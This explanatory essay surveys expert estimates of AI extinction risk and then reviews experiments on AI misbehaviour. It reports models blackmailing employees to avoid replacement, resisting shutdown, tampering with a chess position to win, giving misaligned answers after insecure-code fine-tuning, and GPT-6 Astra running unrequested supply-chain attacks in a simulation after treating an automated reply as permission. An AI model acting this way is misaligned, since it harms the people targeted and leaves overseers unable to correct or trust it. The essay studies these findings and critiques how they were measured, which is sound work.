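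For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point, then asked: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Each respondent divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

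| Group | Replies | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

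The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7 per cent, far below the overall 18 per cent. Two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who travel to a meeting on general intelligence probably already consider it possible and important, so the overall figure depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited.

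Müller and Bostrom's summary puts the chance that the development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" at about one in three, including 13 per cent for outcomes that are merely bad on balance. Respondents gave the two good outcomes more weight, 52 per cent in all.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI venues. The first two covered two machine-learning conferences, and the next two covered six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Changes in the answers should therefore reflect changes in opinion, or in who replied, more than changes in wording.

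| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Like them, it asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

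In 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, which show how much the wording mattered. Each respondent who reached this part of the survey got, at random, one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the causes or time limits they named.

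| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The figure for loss of control should not be higher than the general figure, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the most likely explanation is the wording. People often judge a specific scenario more probable than the general category it belongs to, and "inability to control" describes a specific scenario.

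The 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, this helps confirm the general result, because anyone who gives a 5 per cent chance within a century must give at least that chance with no time limit. The group also pointed out that every respondent answered the older question about extremely bad outcomes, whichever new version they received.

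Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Yet if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could surely do every job too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the two estimates also moved by very different amounts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for every task moved about a dozen years earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. People who had thought carefully about either question would probably not have produced such a gap, so the exact years deserve little trust.

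### How a mean can be three times the median

In the 2023 survey, the same 1,321 answers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2. To see how this can happen, suppose ten researchers give these estimates:

0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70 per cent.

The median, the middle of the list, is 5 per cent. The answers add up to 150, so the mean is 15 per cent, although seven of the ten people gave 10 per cent or less. The two most worried researchers account for 110 of the 150. If the most worried one had answered 90 per cent instead of 70, the mean would rise to 17 per cent and the median would stay the same.

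The real answers were about as spread out as the invented ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that the middle 90 per cent of the real answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A median of 5 per cent means that about half the respondents gave that figure or more and about half gave that figure or less, so it doesn't show that they agreed on it.

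News coverage often missed this distinction. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a "5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which presents the median answer as a shared view. The 5 per cent figure also came from a different question, as the version about loss of control had a median of 10 per cent. Gizmodo's wording also leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive. IT Brew (2024) asked Grace whether the "5%" was good or bad news, and she said it was "totally bad news".

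Quoting the mean instead would make the typical researcher sound three times as worried. The share of respondents who put the risk at or above a given level gives a fairer picture. In 2023, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

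The mean answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 18.3 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent, twice the 2023 median. When AI Impacts combined the answers to all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. Few respondents answer 7 or 8 per cent, because people prefer round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half answer 10 or more. In 2022, the median was 5 per cent, but 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so a few more such answers in every hundred would have doubled the median. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

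The respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Thirty-four per cent said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5 to 9 per cent. Respondents agreed more about research, and 72 per cent favoured more work on AI safety.

Other worries were more common than extinction among the respondents. When AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 per cent said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

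These results are compatible, since somebody can put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, which already exist. But the results also show that researchers mention extinction far more readily when asked about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that framing questions around extinction, as the 2023 survey did, promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Asking the question probably does make extinction seem more plausible to some people, although anyone who finds the idea absurd can answer zero, and many did.

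### The people who didn't answer

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. The 51 per cent of respondents who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were about 760 people, or just under 4 per cent of those invited. It is very unlikely that everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was negligible. But the claim that half of AI researchers see a risk of 10 per cent or more assumes that those who didn't reply hold similar views to those who did.

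Surveys will exaggerate how many experts take the subject seriously if sceptics usually refuse to answer them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time, although he had been a keynote speaker at one of their conferences. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that the others expected advanced AI to take longer. Three answers are too few to be conclusive, and they compared only the predicted dates, not the estimates of harm.

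Grace and colleagues, who had a much larger sample, compared response rates across groups of researchers in 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This rules out some kinds of bias, but not the most worrying kind, in which concern about AI affects whether researchers with the same job and experience reply.

Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an almost identical question to people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median. An added instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded may have raised the answers, but the book's title had probably put off most sceptics. Even specialists in existential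 risk gave lower figures. Before a meeting in 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from that community gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

An invitation to an ordinary survey of AI progress attracts a less one-sided group of respondents. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in the venues it draws on. These researchers may be more worried than average about rapid progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.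 A survey made up mostly of academics could therefore understate that concern, which may partly offset any overstatement that results when sceptics such as Dreyfus refuse to answer.

### Why experts disagree

To find out why the estimates differ, Severin Field surveyed 111 people, about 10 per cent of those he had contacted, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

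Many of the people Field surveyed knew little about the theory of AI safety. Field asked how well they knew several terms, and counted them as unfamiliar with a term if they had at most heard of it. Sixty-three per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are, was unfamiliar to 58 per cent, and the alignment problem to 33 per cent. Nearly everyone knew logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

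Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and they tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Other respondents expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The two groups disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI system would be, much as LeCun and Russell do over the machine that fetches coffee.

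Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved system, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

His data support that only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study and would naturally both know the terms and be worried.

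Field's experiment also counts against the idea that a little reading would change sceptics' minds. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the study couldn't show that the texts had caused the increase. The test was weak, since one short text is unlikely to change a person's worldview.

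Of all the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable if they think the danger is real but smaller than people claim.

### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make researchers good at predicting the future, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world events. In a tournament it held in the summer and autumn of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers estimated risks to humanity, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

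The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a difference that Kauk describes as roughly an order of magnitude. For the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the median was 12 per cent among experts and about 2 per cent among superforecasters. These figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts, because the institute set a deadline and asked about extinction separately from disempowerment.

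Months of discussion barely brought the two groups closer. In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive debate with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 per cent among the worried participants and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, argument and questions, the medians were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

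The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful question was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. Their forecasts were closer for a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the worried group gave a median probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to be about how quickly AI will transform the world and how well people will adapt in the meantime.

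It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. People who specialise in a danger often chose the work because they think the danger is serious, so their high estimates partly reflect selection. Superforecasters don't have that bias, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, such as elections. They may also rely on past frequencies, which are a poor guide to something that has never happened.

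The institute now runs a standing panel on which experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public make specific predictions about AI, so that it can later check who was right. According to Portfolio, the public expected slower progress than the experts did on 71 per cent of the questions. For example, the experts expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 per cent. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

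In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article on the panel, the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "nobody knows", and the second-best is "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high.

### Whether anyone can forecast this

No one has a record of forecasting human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Researchers can at most check how well people predict AI progress, and the results are not encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

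In 2016, Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have since broken that pattern. Their median date was 45 years ahead in 2016 but only 18 years ahead in 2024. Some of these groups must have been badly wrong. Either the earlier respondents underestimated progress for years, or the later ones overreacted to ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

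These errors are about timing and don't show whether researchers also misjudge how machines will behave. Someone who was wrong about when machines would do well in mathematics contests could still be right that engineers will keep control. But the errors weaken the case for relying on any particular percentage, including a reassuringly low one.

Asking AI systems does not solve the problem. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. Eighteen per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. He concluded that the answers were unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflected an average of what people had written.

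### How common the concern is

The surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. Depending on the question, about two fifths to a half of those who replied in 2022, 2023 and 2024 gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The surveys used different samples and several wordings, so one badly written question can't explain the result. Low response rates make the exact share uncertain, but the concern is clearly not confined to a few outspoken people.

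Most researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe don't expect it to. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Some surveys produce more alarming figures because they count smaller disasters as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if people carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

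All of these surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026. More recently, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent not at all plausible. Even a random sample this small could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. Nobody had asked the same people the same question before the summer.

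## Experiments on AI systems

Experiments on existing systems can test parts of the disagreement Field found over whether advanced AI will be a controllable tool or develop drives of its own. They address two premises of the argument: that training can give a machine goals nobody intended, and that machines will act on such goals against people's wishes. The evidence for the first premise is strong, but the evidence for the second is harder to interpret because researchers usually have to invent a situation in which a system could misbehave, and that situation may itself prompt the misbehaviour.

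### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the designers intended. In the classic example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

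In goal misgeneralisation, the score rewards the right thing, but the system learns a goal that matches it only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that played CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent often missed the coin and ran skilfully to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had received no feedback that distinguished the two goals.

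The problem in CoinRun was simple to fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. The experimenters could make this change because they knew that the coin had always been at the end of the level in the original training. Researchers usually don't know which things always occur together in the enormous amount of text used to train a language model.

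Those older programs could each play only one game, but recent language models can find loopholes in tasks that nobody trained them on. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss an experiment in which researchers asked models to play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to alter the recorded position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8 per cent. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated, but object that the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks when they might just have been bad chess.

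In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found milder cheating among AI agents whose job was to improve other models' safety scores. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 broke the rules. In 26 of these, the agent used a trick also known to human researchers, resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would raise its score.

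Training a model to cheat on one kind of task can change how it behaves on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported that models trained to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not malicious in general. Training on some other datasets did produce models that gave malicious answers on many subjects.

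### From bad code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered that effect earlier in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They started with about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for a flaw, and the assistant didn't mention it. Betley's team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples, which means they trained the finished model further on them.

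Next they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which uses the same 56 questions, counts an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o gives it an alignment score below 30 out of 100.

On eight of the questions, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, pointed out that Betley's team had picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The lower figure is a better guide to how widely the effect spread, and it is still surprising for a model whose extra training was entirely code.

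The comparison groups help explain the effect. A copy of the model trained on secure code did not show it, so extra training on programming was not enough to cause it. Another copy also gave normal answers after training on insecure code that users had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. This suggested that the insecure code alone did not cause the effect, and that the model had learned something from examples of an assistant giving people unsafe code without telling them.

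Later work found weaknesses in both comparisons. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the secure and insecure sets shared less than 5 per cent of their requests, so the two copies had seen different questions as well as different answers. Wang and colleagues removed this difference by writing secure and insecure answers to the same requests, and only the insecure answers produced misalignment.

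Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers after the educational training if the new question resembled the training examples, for instance by stating that the task was for educational purposes. This means that giving an innocent reason for the bad code had hidden some of the misalignment.

### How general the effect is

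The effect also appears in models trained on bad advice rather than code. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports. The models answered 168 questions outside those subjects, eight times each, and gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time.

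Some models are more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 models that anyone can download. They trained each on secure and on insecure code, with two runs of each. Only two models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

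Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so a company that knew what to look for could usually prevent it by stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But both models that were consistently affected had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the leading companies' models are generally large.

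A company might also fail to see the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation, which is closer to real training than a set of only bad code. When asked the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent.

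### A villain or a nearby pattern

Wang and colleagues think that bad examples activate a character the model has already learned. They looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that had strengthened during the harmful training, and found one that they called a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If these researchers are right, models may absorb bad values from human writing about villains, as well as the good values Heylighen hopes they will absorb.

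In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that harmful training causes a general switch to an evil character. Before the harmful training, they measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the misalignment by about half. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, they found no such relationship with distance.

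Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the harm varied from question to question and that the original model's internal activity partly predicted it. This evidence counts against the idea that the model has become entirely evil, but it is compatible with a more limited version of Wang's explanation, in which the villain appears only in some settings.

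On either account, training produced behaviour that nobody had asked for, which supports the first premise. It is less clear whether training produced a goal. A model that recommends robbing a bank in one answer and praises a dictator in the next may not be working toward anything. Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code, so whatever the model had learned was not hard to remove, at least as far as they could tell from its answers to their questions.

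### Tests of replacement and shutdown

To gather evidence on the second premise, researchers have put models in situations where obedience conflicts with something else. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as office assistants in invented firms. A model might learn from the firm's email that it was about to be replaced, and that an employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In its account, partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that models from every major company it tested were willing to do something harmful in at least some cases, but that it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

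The design makes it hard to tell why the models did this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have chosen blackmail because they were solving a puzzle. Some models also justified their actions by the value they brought to the firm rather than by a wish to survive. Based on this and a second study, the paper concludes that self-preservation in current models is only "weakly plausible".

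In a second test, by the non-profit Palisade Research, models worked through a series of maths problems and were told partway through that they would be shut down. Some prevented the shutdown so that they could carry on, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow it.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team repeated this test with the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the team told the model that complying with shutdown took priority over the maths, it stopped resisting.

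That result fits Russell's coffee-fetching machine, which stays on only to finish its task, better than it fits the idea that training had given the model a general desire to stay in operation. It is less reassuring for cases where instructions leave priorities unclear, as people's instructions often do. Clear rules don't always help either. In Anthropic's office scenarios, some models still blackmailed people after being told not to.

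Questionnaires are even weaker evidence. In a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, models with more training from human feedback were more likely to say they would rather not be shut down. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing to continue in this test doesn't demonstrate a motive for continuing.

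### The September 2026 simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more demanding test on 28 September 2026. It gave OpenAI's models a cybersecurity exercise inside a simulated version of the internet and recorded whether they carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack.

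| Model | Runs with a completed attack on an out-of-scope target |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |

Nobody had asked for these attacks, and no real system was involved. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity in Astra, so the figures measure what the model tends to do without those filters, not what its customers can expect.

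Unclear instructions can explain only part of the result. When AISI tightened the wording to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still sometimes carried out complete attacks on the simulated internet. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human employee might have done the same, but in some runs Astra had already noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

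Skill probably accounts for some of the difference between the models, since the table counts only successful attacks, and a model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it is. In a later test, AISI told models to break into a well-defended simulated company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

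OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. The Italian IT firm noze, in its article *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the results as 48.2 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering independent findings, which appeared only in the longer technical document.

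Both sets of results could be accurate. A model may behave better than its predecessor on thousands of ordinary tasks and worse in one unusual situation, and an average over the ordinary tasks would barely reflect the worse behaviour. Both organisations acknowledged that a model may act differently when it detects signs of a test. AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt similar attacks outside a simulation, but its figures can't show how often.

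### Lessons from apes

A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues at AISI had published the best-known criticism of this kind of research. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace filmed his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted every sign. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it and that much of Nim's signing was a jumble of requests for food, and funding for the field collapsed.

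Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. Their example was a famous report that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. In that test, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. They also found that many studies lacked a proper comparison group, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described their results in words that assume the model has intentions, such as "pretend" and "willing".

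They objected that the frightening story in the shutdown tests can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model given two conflicting instructions will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, and nobody would consider that dangerous. They also suggested that a model that blackmails a fictional employee may be like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance reveals little about how he behaves in his own life.

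These criticisms apply well to the blackmail scenarios, whose designers put strong pressure on the models and removed the harmless options. They apply less well to emergent misalignment, and Summerfield and colleagues praised Betley's paper for carefully testing when the behaviour generalises. In its own simulation, AISI also avoided some of the faults by counting attacks across many runs, comparing three models and varying the instructions.

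The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring when a model has real tools. A model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a company's email would send a real threat, unlike an actor with a prop gun. The comparison does show that rates from invented scenarios can't predict how often models would do this in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues said they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

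### Repairing known failures

If unwanted behaviour comes from training, more training might remove it. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that do this without human help. They chose ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and giving in to harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods and testing them on a small model.

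The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and it mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured the agents, which could learn from about 150 tries while the researchers had only one.

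In a side experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, the agents reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, closing only about a quarter of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Most of the models were also far smaller than the ones people worry about. In a separate trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model than their own. They raised its score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

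The result is good evidence for Carlsmith's expectation that engineers will fix many of the faults they can find. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and they warned that the agents would have nothing to work on if failures were rare or unknown. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on tasks where people can't easily check the answer, automated research could contain errors that neither people nor machines notice, and so lead a company to believe that an unsafe system is safe.

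Dubiński and colleagues showed on a small scale how misalignment might go undetected. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a question looked like code. Chen and colleagues used unseen tests and open-ended conversations to guard against this, which makes a hidden failure less likely but does not rule it out.

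### How to recognise a stable goal

A system with a stable goal would work toward the same result in many situations, including ones where nobody had hinted at it. The explanations of shutdown resistance predict different behavior, so experimenters could distinguish between them by changing one feature of the test at a time.

| Change to the test | If the model is confused about priorities | If it is playing a part | If it has a stable goal of staying on |
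|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says that shutdown comes before the task | Resistance stops | Depends on the part | Resistance continues |
| The model has already finished its task | Resistance stops | Depends on the part | Resistance continues |
| A dull setting replaces the dramatic story | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance continues |

Gemini's behaviour in the Google DeepMind test matches the first column. The third column is too simple in one respect, because a model that weakly preferred to stay on but more strongly preferred to obey would also stop when told to. To detect a weak preference, experimenters would have to offer the model a choice where obedience didn't matter and see whether it gave up something else to keep running.

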